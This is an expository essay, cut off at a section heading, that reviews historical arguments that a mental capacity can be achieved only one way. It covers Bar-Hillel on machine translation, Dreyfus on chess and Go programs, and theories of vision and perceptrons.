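# The track record of arguments that a mental capacity can only be built one way

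## How the argument works and how to judge whether it held

Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers have often argued that a mental capacity can come about in only one way. A capacity is something a mind or machine can do, such as recognising a cup, speaking grammatically or planning a route, regardless of how it does it. A mechanism is the process or structure that gives a system the capacity. A necessity claim is the claim that no system can have a given capacity without a given mechanism, usually the one that people seem to use. Later machines have provided tests of many of these claims. A newer one is that an AI can be safe only if it has human-like motives, such as sympathy or the wish for approval.

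A clear early example comes from machine translation. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who in 1951 became the first person to earn a living from research in the field, argued against its main ambition in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). His example was a short passage about a child who looks for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing instrument or an enclosure for small children. Every competent reader picks the enclosure at once, because readers know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and fountain pens are. The translation programs of the time relied on dictionaries, grammar and neighbouring words, and contained no facts about size. Bar-Hillel concluded that no "existing or imaginable program" would get the word right, except by a trick that would fail on the next example.

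Bar-Hillel thought his colleagues' proposal to give the machine the facts was "utterly chimerical". A translation machine would need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, and there is no end to the facts people know. Someone who knows that a room holds exactly eight chairs also knows that it holds more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. Nobody had a serious scheme for making a machine draw such inferences when a person would.

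Without the chairs and pens, the argument has a form that recurs across the study of the mind:

1. People achieve capacity F by mechanism M.
2. The known alternatives to M fail.
3. So anything that achieves F must have M.

Bar-Hillel added that no machine could have M, so no machine would achieve F. Others have drawn the more practical conclusion that engineers should build M into machines.

The premise about people can be wrong, since nobody observes most of their own mental processing. Bar-Hillel ran no experiment on how readers settle on "playpen"; he relied on an explanation that seemed obvious and may well be right. But even a correct account of how people do something describes only one way that works. To show that it is the only way, the argument has to rule out every alternative, and this step usually fails. Showing that the known alternatives fail is not enough, and Bar-Hillel moved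 from that claim to the one he needed by adding the words "or imaginable".

### Alternatives that nobody had thought of

Philosophers of science call this pattern eliminative inference. Konstantinou (2022), in *Kyle Stanford, "The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives"*, defines it as drawing a conclusion by excluding all its competitors, and traces the worry about it to the physicist Pierre Duhem, who asked whether anyone could dare to assert that no other hypothesis is imaginable. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Kyle Stanford argued from history that scientists repeatedly accepted a theory after eliminating every rival they could think of, only for later scientists to come up with another that fitted the old evidence about as well. He calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives. An elimination is reliable only if there is good reason to think that the list of candidates included all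 the serious ones, and Stanford argues that in fundamental science it often did not.

Claims about what a mind must contain are more exposed to the problem Stanford described in theories of nature, because a rival design only has to work and need not be the true account of anything. One system that does F without M is enough to refute "no system can do F without M". The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "philosophers' syndrome" for mistaking a failure of imagination for an insight into necessity.

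This objection can be made too easily. Anyone can say "perhaps there is another way" about any elimination, including the sound ones, and science could not do without eliminations. Some are sound because there is a reason that covers the cases nobody has examined. Computer scientists have such a reason for sorting. They have proved that any method that sorts a long list by comparing pairs of items needs, in the worst case, on the order of *n* log *n* comparisons for *n* items, and the proof covers methods that nobody has invented yet. Nobody has ever had a proof of that kind about the word "pen". Even the sorting proof applies only to methods that compare pairs, so a program that sorts numbers by their digits instead is not subject to the bound.

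Bar-Hillel did consider a rival fairly close to what eventually worked. In 1949 the mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested that a machine could settle the meaning of a word by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that surrounding text is enough only for an intelligent reader, who supplies the missing knowledge. *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960), the survey to which he attached the demonstration, also has a section against overestimating statistics. His list omitted the possibility that a program might pick up much of the reader's background knowledge from the statistics of a vast amount of other text.

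### What counts as the same mechanism

Judging a claim that a capacity requires a particular mechanism depends a good deal on how closely one describes the mechanism. In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr proposed that a full account of an information-processing system has three levels. From top to bottom, they are what the system computes and why, the procedure it uses and the form in which it holds information, and the material that carries out the procedure. A shop till, for example, computes sums. Its procedure might be to add the digits from the right and carry, and its material might be gears or transistors. A person with a pencil can follow the same procedure in different material, and a till that works in binary can reach the same total by a different procedure. Capacities belong to Marr's top level and mechanisms to the two below it. A necessity claim can therefore concern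 procedure or material, and evidence against one kind of claim may not count against the other.

Hilary Putnam gave the best-known argument against tying the mind to one material. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, Putnam argued in 1967 against the theory that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. If pain is one kind of brain state, then every creature that feels pain must share that state, including octopuses and reptiles. That is unlikely, because nervous systems differ a great deal between such animals and evolution often arrives at the same function by separate routes. Putnam inferred that physically different states can produce the same mental state, which is therefore not identical to any one of them. This is the thesis of multiple realizability. If it is true of a capacity, that capacity does not require one particular material.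 The capacity could still require one particular procedure, since an octopus and a human might run the same procedure in different tissue.

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale objected in 1999 that philosophers had been describing pain coarsely enough for human and octopus pain to count as the same, but brains finely enough for human and octopus brains to count as different. They argued that mental kinds and brain kinds do match when both are described at the same level of detail. Neuroscientists rely on that match whenever they study a macaque's visual system to learn about the human one.

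Polger and Shapiro, in *Multiple Realizability and Evidence*, add that two things are a real case of multiple realization only if they do the same job and the differences between them affect how they do it. Two crows with different numbers of feathers do not have two kinds of wing, and in an earlier example of Shapiro's, a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one pull corks in the same way. Polger and Shapiro find that many of the usual examples fail this test, because the two systems do not do quite the same thing or differ inside only as individuals of the same kind do. They allow that some cases, perhaps including the brain's rewiring of itself after injury, may pass.

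Changing how specifically M is described can make almost any claim that a capacity requires M look true or false. A loose enough description fits every successful system, and a detailed enough one fits only humans. A fair judge has to test the claim at the level of detail originally given. If only a looser version survives, the judge should also check that it still rules out something somebody might have built, which "translation requires whatever it takes to translate" does not.

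### What kind of claim it was

Bar-Hillel (1962) wrote that the quality of unaided machine translation, even of scientific texts, "will never approach that of qualified human translators". This is a performance claim, because a working system could refute it. A definitional claim is about what deserves the name of the capacity. John Searle, for example, argued that a computer could behave just like a speaker of Chinese and still not understand a word. No performance can refute that argument, which is legitimate because the dispute is over what understanding is. The problem is switching from one type of claim to the other. Someone who said in 1960 that machines would never translate well, and who now says that what they do is not really translation, has switched to a claim that no performance can refute.

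Necessity claims are also often unclear about where M comes from. "F requires M" may mean that any system that achieves F must have M, or that M must be built in (by designers in a machine, by genes in an animal). If a system develops M during training, this supports the first claim and refutes the second. Bar-Hillel wrote of a machine "supplied with" an encyclopedia and did not discuss one that might acquire its own.

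Philosophical arguments are rarely sorted in this way. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) developed a method for extracting testable claims from them. They treat any falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction. When an argument seems to contain none, they look for the most reasonable falsifiable version of it, or of the intuitions behind it, and then for the unstated assumptions it depends on.

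Armstrong and colleagues discuss the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who argued in 1961 that Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out AI. The theorem shows that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic has a true sentence that it cannot prove, equivalent to "this sentence has no proof in the system". Lucas thought that people can see this sentence is true, but that a machine could not see the truth of its own equivalent sentence. Taken literally, his argument puts no clear limit on what a machine could do, but Armstrong and colleagues extract a weaker prediction from it, that self-reference will be a problem for advanced AIs. They also find a hidden assumption that a real program is more like a formal reasoner with unlimited logical powers than like a person, who copes despite being inconsistent. They analyze Hubert Dreyfus's attack on early AI and Searle's argument in the same way.

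The method has drawbacks, and its inventors admit most of them. An extracted prediction is usually weaker than the original, and the original author may disown it. The person extracting it may also unintentionally choose a version that is easy to refute. Armstrong and colleagues warn against this and against hindsight, so they judge the original wording and ignore what its author said about it decades later.

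### Judging a claim afterwards

Most of the machines that have recently tested necessity claims are neural networks. A neural network consists of many simple units, arranged in layers and joined by connections of adjustable strength. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives, weighted by the strengths of the connections, and passes a result to the next layer, until the last layer produces the output. To train the network, a program compares its output on an example with the desired one, calculates how much each connection contributed to the error, and adjusts all the strengths slightly to reduce it. The program repeats this over a great many examples. A language model is a neural network trained in this way to predict text. Developers then usually train it further to follow instructions and solve tasks, often partly through reinforcement learning, in which a rule or a grader computes a reward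 for what the system does and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely.

Engineers choose the arrangement of a neural network's units, the examples and the rewards, but they do not write the procedure the network ends up with and often do not know what it is. Older symbolic programs, by contrast, apply explicit rules to explicit symbols. Many philosophers once took such programs as the only serious model of thought. Millière (2024), in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science In the Age of Deep Learning*, concludes from the record of neural networks that the symbolic view is no longer the "only game in town". He leaves open whether the networks' mechanisms resemble human ones.

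Four questions, then, are worth asking about any necessity claim once there is something to test it against:

1. What exactly did its holders say was necessary?
2. What did people later build or find?
3. Did the mechanism turn up inside it?
4. What does it still do worse than people?

The claim failed if a system has the capacity without the mechanism. It held in a more abstract form if the mechanism as stated was unnecessary, but a looser description of it fits the systems that succeeded and excludes some that failed. It is undecided if no system has the capacity yet, if nobody can tell what happens inside the systems that do, or if the parties disagree about what would count.

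Bar-Hillel, writing before language models existed, said that translation needs knowledge of the world and assumed that somebody would have to enter it. *Language models imply world models* (2026), a post on the blog The Universe of Discourse, describes a small trial of Bar-Hillel's sentence on Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Claude replied that "pen" most likely meant a playpen or animal pen, since a box would not fit inside a writing pen. The post notes that Claude's training text presumably contained Bar-Hillel's article. The sentence is famous enough that He, Wang and colleagues (2025) named a set of 1,200 test items after it in *The Box is in the Pen*.

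Broader tests are better evidence. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 models on choosing the right sense of a word in context from a dictionary's list, and the best model was right 95.6% of the time. Having the list makes the task easier, but Bar-Hillel's own example also gave the two senses. Whole translations have also improved. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) analyzed ratings from WMT, a yearly evaluation in which annotators mark the errors in machine translations and in a human reference translation. The human version came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, and in none of the three pairs in 2024. Reference translations vary in quality, so these results don't show that machines beat the best translators, but they are more than enough to refute the "never approach" claim.

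It is harder to say whether the model uses the human mechanism. *The Universe of Discourse* argues that coherent speech plausibly requires a model of much of the world, that Claude speaks coherently, and that Claude therefore probably has such a model. This argument assumes the necessity claim, so it cannot also be evidence for it. Independent evidence has to come from the network's internal workings. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) points to rules of thumb for particular numbers and units rather than a general sense of size. Comparing quantities is a different task from knowing that toy boxes are bigger than fountain pens, so the finding does not settle how a model interprets "pen", but it is a reason not to assume that a model that gives humanlike answers reaches them the way people do.

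Machines also still make mistakes on sentences like Bar-Hillel's. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,456 inputs that most leading systems mistranslate, each with a correct human translation. In one, two new nurses share the men's 100-metre world record, but Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all chose a Czech word for female nurses. Contributors deliberately looked for failures, so the collection doesn't show how common they are. Bar-Hillel granted that his examples might be rare, but maintained that a machine would need a human editor as long as they came up at all. By that standard machines still need one, but so do human translators. Kim and colleagues report that between 19% and 87% of segments in the human reference translations, depending on the language pair, contain at least one marked error. Philippov and colleagues found that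 a top model did significantly worse than expert lexicographers at the finest distinctions between word senses, where the experts also often disagree with one another.

Bar-Hillel was therefore partly right. His "never" was wrong, but his more careful 1960 claim, that high-quality automatic translation would not arrive in the foreseeable future, held for decades. His claim about knowledge held in a more abstract form. The systems that translate well have absorbed much information about the world that no dictionary or grammar contains, without anyone having to write the encyclopedia for them. The programs of 1960 had no way to absorb such information.

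## Chess, Go and human judgement

Chess is a cleaner test than translation because the rules determine who won, so nobody has to rate the output. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, forecast that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and would also prove an important new theorem. It took forty years for a computer to beat the champion. Muehlhauser (2016) traced many early AI forecasts to their sources and found that later writers had exaggerated some of them, but Simon's forecast set a specific deadline.

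Simon was confident partly because he thought he knew roughly how masters play. A chess position allows about 30 legal moves, each of those allows about 30 replies, and after three moves by each side there are 30⁶, or 729 million, lines of play. Simon and his colleagues Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw estimated that a human player considers fewer than 100 positions before moving. They inferred that masters have good rules of thumb for picking the few moves worth examining. The programmer's job was to discover those rules and write them down. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, the first AI researchers also believed that the same principles were behind great chess and all intelligent behaviour.

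### What Dreyfus thought computers lacked

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus agreed that strong play requires selection but denied that masters select by following rules. His main evidence was a transcript, published by Newell and Simon, of a player thinking aloud. The player first notices that an enemy rook is undefended, which Dreyfus called "zeroing in", and only then works through moves and replies, which he called "counting out". Finding the rook by checking every piece and its possible defenders would use up far too many of those 100 positions.

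Dreyfus thought it unlikely that the player had done the checking unconsciously, since an unconscious process that was fast and accurate could have gone on to find the best move, leaving no reason to switch to slow, conscious counting. He proposed that the player takes in the board as a whole. In his view, cues from all over the board stay at the edge of awareness, like the ticking of a clock that people notice only when it stops, and make one area look promising or dangerous.

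Dreyfus (1972) added better evidence in *What Computers Can't Do*. The psychologist and chess master Adriaan de Groot had shown players a position for three to seven seconds and asked them to reproduce it. Grandmasters did so perfectly, and weaker players did appreciably worse. MacHack, a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, had once examined 26,000 alternatives for a single tournament move, whereas a person might consider 100 or 200. These findings are good evidence that people play chess differently from the programs of the time, but they don't show how a machine has to play.

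Some of Dreyfus's claims were only about the chess programs of the time. He wrote in 1965 that none could play even amateur chess, that the Newell, Shaw and Simon program had lost to a ten-year-old novice, and that the known heuristics either threw out good moves or let the number of lines of play grow unmanageably. He also argued that digital computers in general could make little headway with activities like chess and Go, because these call for "global intuition" as well as counting, and digital computers handle only discrete, unambiguous pieces of information. He did not say that no machine could ever succeed, but he thought significant progress would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only existing example.

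Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, arranged a chess game between Dreyfus and the program MacHack, which MacHack won. Dreyfus protested that his remark about amateur chess described the programs of 1965 and was not a prediction. Papert (1968) emphasized this episode in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, but his other arguments matter more. He objected that Dreyfus took the failure of one method as proof that no method could work. He also denied that people's impressions of their own thinking show how a machine must get the same result.

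Papert's best example was checkers. Dreyfus had classed it as a game that computers could manage by counting, and Arthur Samuel's program had already beaten a former Connecticut champion. Papert replied that checkers players seem to judge the whole board much as chess players do, so people's apparent use of such judgement cannot show that a machine needs it. The difference that mattered to a programmer was the number of legal moves per position, about 7 in checkers and 30 in chess. Papert wrote that Dreyfus's theory had room for no number between "twenty" and "enormous". Dreyfus never asked what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do.

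Armstrong and colleagues still judge the 1965 paper remarkably prescient. Dreyfus expected the period's optimism to fade, and he saw that people and programs solved problems in very different ways. They fault him for taking his conclusions to extremes and not foreseeing that researchers would develop new methods. They also credit him with predicting that decent chess programs were a long way off. That credit is generous, because a program beat him at chess within about two years.

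### Deep Blue

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program that only played chess would be able to beat every human player. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

In May 1997 Deep Blue, a computer built by IBM, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, with two wins, one loss and three draws. It did so mostly by counting out. Suppose that White has only two moves, developing a knight or taking a pawn with the queen, and that Black has two replies to each. The program scores the four resulting positions in pawns, from White's side:

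- After the knight move, one reply leaves the game level (0) and the other loses Black a pawn (+1). Black will choose the first, so the knight move is worth 0.
- After the queen takes the pawn, the first reply that the program examines captures the queen. White has won a pawn and lost a piece worth nine, which makes −8.

The program can now stop. Whatever the other reply to the queen move leads to, Black can hold White to −8, and the knight move is better. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, differs from a master's selection because it needs no sense of which moves look promising. The lines it skips provably cannot change the choice. How many it skips depends on the order in which the program examines the moves, and with perfect ordering the savings are huge:

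| Moves ahead, counting both sides | Final positions with 30 moves each time | Final positions with perfect pruning |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2 | 900 | 59 |
| 4 | 810,000 | 1,799 |
| 6 | 729 million | 53,999 |
| 12 | 530,000 trillion | 1.5 billion |

Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, who built the machine, reported in *Deep Blue* (2002) that it examined an average of 126 million positions a second during the match. At that speed, searching every line twelve moves ahead would take more than 130 years, but a pruned search with perfect move ordering would take about twelve seconds. Real programs fall well short of perfect ordering, but in three minutes Deep Blue typically searched about twelve moves ahead, and it followed forcing lines much further. Dreyfus was right that the number of lines grows exponentially, but pruning roughly halves the exponent, and fast chips made the remaining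 search feasible.

Deep Blue contained chess knowledge. It scored the position at the end of each line of play by about 8,000 features, such as the safety of the king, which its designers had chosen and weighted with help from grandmasters. But it had no general intelligence. Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, noted that it could not answer the question of whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one. Davis was writing after Kasparov won an earlier match in 1996. He thought that the machine's play had already disproved Hofstadter's prediction, but that Kasparov's victory bore out its deeper point, because he had won by stepping back from the game, finding the machine's weaknesses and exploiting them. Kasparov lost the rematch, which removed that evidence.

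In a profile excerpted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, Hofstadter later said that Deep Blue's good chess reveals nothing about how Kasparov sees a board. He is probably right, and he had long wanted AI to explain human thought. But his 1979 answer was about whether such a program could win.

### Go and trained intuition

Deep Blue's approach did not transfer to Go, a board game in which players surround territory with stones. A Go position allows about 250 moves, so two moves by each side give almost four billion possible sequences. Programmers also struggled to write a rule for scoring positions, because a stone's value can depend on fights elsewhere on the board that end dozens of moves later. Nearly two decades after Kasparov's defeat, Dreyfus's account still looked right for Go.

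DeepMind's AlphaGo changed that in March 2016 by beating Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. David Silver, Aja Huang and colleagues described an earlier version in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (2016). They trained one neural network on 30 million positions from strong players' games to predict the next move, and it picked the human's choice 57% of the time. They then improved it by having it play against copies of itself. They trained a second network to estimate who would win from the position alone.

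The search uses the first network to decide where to look. It tries one line of play after another, and at each position it picks the next move by adding two numbers. One is the average result of the lines already tried through that move. The other is a bonus, which apart from a constant is

*P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*),

where *P* is the probability that the network gives the move, *N* is the number of lines tried from the position, and *n* is how many of them went through that move. After 100 lines, a move with a probability of 40% that the program has tried 50 times gets a bonus of 0.4 × 10 / 51, or about 0.08. A move with a probability of 2% that it has tried once gets 0.02 × 10 / 2, or 0.10. If the two have done equally well so far, the program tries the neglected one next. The network's first impression therefore guides the search strongly at the start, and the results can overrule it.

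AlphaZero, the successor, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without any human games. It started with the rules and random moves, then played itself, using the search to choose its moves. After each batch of games, DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves the search had preferred and the eventual winner. As the network improved, the search became stronger and gave the network better examples to learn from. Silver and colleagues reported in 2018 that in a 1,000-game chess match against Stockfish, then a leading conventional program, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish.

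This design supports much of what Dreyfus said. The network processes the whole board in one pass and picks out a few promising moves, which is close to what he called zeroing in, and the search then counts out the possible continuations. Dreyfus had suggested in 1965 that a person who zeroed in and left the counting to a machine would be a formidable player. He was wrong that zeroing in needed a person or a new kind of computer. He had quoted Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who hoped for computers whose individual components would have no simple, easily described function. The units of a neural network fit that description rather well, but the network is a program that runs on digital hardware.

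AlphaZero examined 60,000 positions a second, still far more than the 100 a human player considers per move. Its network supplied only part of its strength. In 2017 DeepMind tested AlphaGo Zero, a forerunner that played only Go, on a rating scale where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. The program rated 5,185 with its search and 3,055 without it. The network alone was nearly as strong as the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion 5–0 in 2015.

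### Chess without search

Anian Ruoss and colleagues, also at DeepMind, tested how well a network could play chess with no search in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024). They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position, which gave about 15 billion examples. They then trained a network with 270 million adjustable connection strengths to reproduce the estimates. The network plays by scoring every legal move and choosing the best, without working through any replies.

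The network reached a rating of 2,895 against people in fast games on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and it solved more than 93% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Its rating against other programs was only 2,299. It also tended to make no progress in positions that it had completely won, so the researchers let Stockfish choose the move in some of those. The network itself did not search during games, but it learned from estimates produced by searching for 50 milliseconds on each move.

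The network's only input was the current position. Dreyfus had argued that a master sees a move as one step in a developing pattern, and he criticized chess programs for treating each position afresh, like a problem in a book. Strong play turns out to require very little information about earlier moves, apart from what is needed to apply rules such as the one that allows a draw when a position occurs three times.

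A network that plays without search might still look ahead internally. Erik Jenner and colleagues checked for this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, with its search switched off. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. Each solution is at least three moves long, counting the opponent's reply.

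The network keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues ran it on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version with a different answer, then copied the numbers for one square from the altered run into the original. This had little effect for most squares, but for the square where the follow-up move would land, it often destroyed the network's preference for the right first move, although no piece was due there until two moves later. They also found components that carry information from that square back to the square of the first move. A small program trained to read the internal numbers predicted the follow-up move's destination 92% of the time.

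This is stronger evidence than good play alone, because when the researchers changed the supposed look-ahead, the network's answer changed too. But they had picked puzzles in which one line is clearly best, so the result shows look-ahead in some positions, not a general search procedure. Diogo Cruz followed this up in *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* (2025) and found signs that the same network handles information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line, though how much it does so varies a lot with the position. Nobody programmed this into the network; it arose in training, presumably because it helped to predict good moves.

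### What was necessary after all

Trained judgement has a weakness that people mostly lack. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength. The attacker lures KataGo into building a ring of stones and then surrounds the ring, and KataGo doesn't detect the danger until too late. The attacker otherwise plays badly and loses to human amateurs, but people can learn its trick, and a strong amateur used it to win 14 of 15 games against KataGo. Some of the same researchers later tried several defences, and newly trained attackers beat all of them. KataGo also searches ahead, but its search relies on its network to identify dangerous positions.

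Hofstadter's claim failed, since none of these programs can do anything except play board games. Dreyfus's claim about digital computers failed too. His claim about intuition held up better in Go than in chess. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion with a handwritten scoring rule, so chess did not require learned judgement of positions, even though the best programs now use it. Stockfish added a small neural network in 2020 and dropped its handwritten scoring rule in 2024. In Go, no program has beaten top professionals without a network that evaluates the whole board without looking ahead, and the programs that relied on search alone got no further than the level of strong amateurs. There the claim has held in a more abstract form, with the judgement learned from games. Nobody has proved that Go requires such judgement, and a much faster machine or a better scoring rule might still make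 it unnecessary, as happened in chess.

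## Vision and built-in models of objects

Chess and Go programs receive the position as a list of pieces and squares. A program that looks at a photograph of a chessboard receives only the brightness and colour of each point, and most of those numbers change when someone moves the camera or dims the lights. To recognise a knight, it has to give the same answer despite these changes. Researchers have proposed that people do this by building a three-dimensional description of the object, by relying on how the view changes as their eyes and body move, or mainly through the layered wiring of the visual cortex. People have also treated all three ideas as claims about what a machine would need, though some of the researchers who proposed them made no such claim.

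### Objects as solid parts

David Marr thought vision works in stages. It finds edges and patches in the image, then estimates the distance and slant of each visible surface from where the viewer stands, and finally describes the object's shape in a way that does not depend on the viewer. Marr and Nishihara (1977), in *Representation and Recognition of the Spatial Organization of Three Dimensional Shapes*, worked out this last stage. At the coarsest level of their scheme, a human figure is a single thick stick. That stick divides into six, for the head, torso, arms and legs. An arm then divides into upper arm and forearm, and so on down to the fingers. The scheme describes the positions of the parts relative to the object. A horse's leg joins its body at the same place whichever way the horse is facing, so one stored description can serve for every view.

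Biederman (1987), in *Recognition-by-Components*, proposed that people recognise most objects as arrangements of about 36 simple solids, such as blocks, cylinders and cones, which he called geons. He compared them to the 44 or so speech sounds that make up every English word. An arc attached to the side of a cylinder makes a cup, and the same arc on top makes a pail. In this account, the visual system can pick out geons from properties of edges, such as being straight or parallel, that survive most changes of viewpoint. Two or three geons are often enough to identify an object, which would explain why people recognise things that are half hidden. Colour and texture are secondary, except for materials like sand and a few objects like hairbrushes.

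The case for built-in models of objects was an argument by elimination. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational models of vision object recognition*, for most kinds of object it has proved impossible to find "specifiable properties of the image" that all recognisable views share. A cup seen from above and a cup seen from the side have little in common that a programmer could write down, but a system might learn a shared property that nobody can specify.

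Marr and Nishihara derived their scheme by asking what any description used to recognise shapes should be like, so their reasons apply to machines as much as to people. But Marr expected designers of vision machines to find workable schemes without insurmountable difficulty, and thought it would be harder to discover which one people use. Biederman subtitled his paper "A Theory of Human Image Understanding". Neither theory required a machine to represent objects as solid parts in order to recognise a cup. To show that it must, one would have to rule out the alternatives.

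### Vision and movement

In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark except for sessions in a carousel, which held two at a time. One kitten walked, and a linkage carried the other through the same turns in a small gondola, so both saw much the same things. Afterwards the walkers put out their paws when lowered towards a surface, and they avoided an apparent drop. The passengers did neither reliably, although they caught up after a couple of days of moving freely in the light. The experiment concerned how kittens learn to guide their movements by sight, and did not test whether the passengers could tell objects apart.

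O'Regan and Noë (2001), in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, went much further, holding that seeing is a way of exploring the world, guided by practical knowledge of how the input changes when one moves. For example, the image expands as one walks forward and goes blank in a blink. They illustrate this with a missile guidance system that has to allow for how the target's image shifts whenever the missile turns. They extend their account of visual awareness to "a machine for that matter", so the claim covers any system that sees. But the claim is largely definitional. A program that labelled every photograph correctly would not refute it, because on their account a system that never explores does not see.

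Computer scientists had made a similar claim about performance in the late 1980s. They pointed out that some problems have a unique solution for an observer who can move but not for a passive one, as Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) recount in *An Exam for Active Observers*. For example, it is impossible to tell from a single photograph whether an object is small and near or large and far away. The mathematics is sound, but it leaves open how well a passive system could do by guessing from experience, such as by assuming that something that looks like a car is the size of a car, which is usually true.

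### What a single layer cannot do

The project of building vision out of simple units, loosely modelled on neurons, began with the perceptron of the late 1950s. Its trained part was a single unit that switches on if the weighted total of its inputs exceeds a threshold. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that there are things such a unit cannot compute. The simplest is "exclusive or", or XOR, where the unit should switch on when exactly one of two inputs is on. Call the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and the threshold *t*. Four conditions have to hold:

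- With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the unit must stay off, so 0 ≤ *t*.
- With only the first input on, the unit must switch on, so *w*₁ > *t*.
- With only the second on, it must also switch on, so *w*₂ > *t*.
- With both on, it must stay off, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *t*.

Adding the two middle conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ > *t*, which contradicts the last condition. No choice of weights works, so training cannot find one.

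A second layer solves the problem. One unit detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are, and a third subtracts the second from the first. Minsky and Papert knew this, and their deeper theorems concern perceptrons in which fixed detectors, each covering part of an image, feed the trained unit. Such a perceptron can determine whether the number of black points is odd only if at least one detector covers every point. If each detector is limited to a fixed number of points, regardless of the image's size, the perceptron cannot determine whether a figure is in one piece.

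These are proofs of the same kind as the one about sorting, and they have held, but people drew wrong conclusions from them. A university course chapter, *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, compares the theorems with the beliefs they gave rise to, such as that neural networks in general cannot compute XOR and are useless for vision. It attributes these beliefs to a loss of nuance as the results reached funding agencies. Minsky and Papert also bear some responsibility, because they added an "intuitive judgment" that extending the approach to more layers would be "sterile", although they called the question important for research. Only a year earlier, Papert had criticised Dreyfus for treating the failure of one method as the failure of all. In 1969 nobody had an efficient way to train several layers. By 1986 researchers had shown that the procedure now in general use could do it, and XOR was one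 of their examples.

### Convolutional networks and the visual cortex

The design that eventually worked came from the brain. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to an edge at a particular angle and place, and others that respond to the same edge anywhere within a small region. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built a network, the neocognitron, that alternates layers modelled on these two kinds of cell. He wanted to learn how the brain recognises patterns and did not claim that every machine would have to do it that way. Few people seem to have made the strict claim that a machine must work like the cortex to see. The cortex was mostly a reason to expect that copying it would work.

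A convolutional network, which develops Fukushima's design, classifies a photograph roughly as follows:

1. The image arrives as a grid of, say, 224 by 224 points with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers.
2. A filter, which is a small grid of weights, slides across the image. At each position the network multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the results. If each row of a 3-by-3 filter is −1, 0, 1, a patch that is dark (0) except for a bright right-hand column (1) gives 3, and an evenly lit patch gives 0. The filter detects vertical edges.
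3. The network replaces negative results with zero. It does the same for dozens of other filters, which produces one map for each.
4. It shrinks the maps, often by keeping only the largest value in each block of four, so that the exact position of an edge matters less.
5. Further layers apply filters to these maps. They can respond to combinations of edges, then to textures and parts such as eyes or wheels.
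6. The last layer turns the final maps into a score for each category, and the highest score is the answer.

Training sets all the weights in a convolutional network. The only built-in constraints are that each filter covers a small neighbourhood of the image and that the same filter applies everywhere. A 3-by-3 filter over three colours needs 27 weights, whereas a unit connected to the whole of a 224-by-224 colour image would need 150,528.

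Yann LeCun and colleagues were already training such networks to read handwritten digits in 1989. The breakthrough came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered one in a yearly contest based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their network chose among 1,000 categories, and the right label was missing from its five best guesses 15.3% of the time. The runner-up, which used features that people had designed, missed 26.2%. The basic design was old, and the main changes were 1.2 million training photographs and graphics processors fast enough to process them in under a week, along with some better training techniques. By 2015 the best networks missed under 4%, fewer than a person who had practised for the test.

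### Less structure and more data

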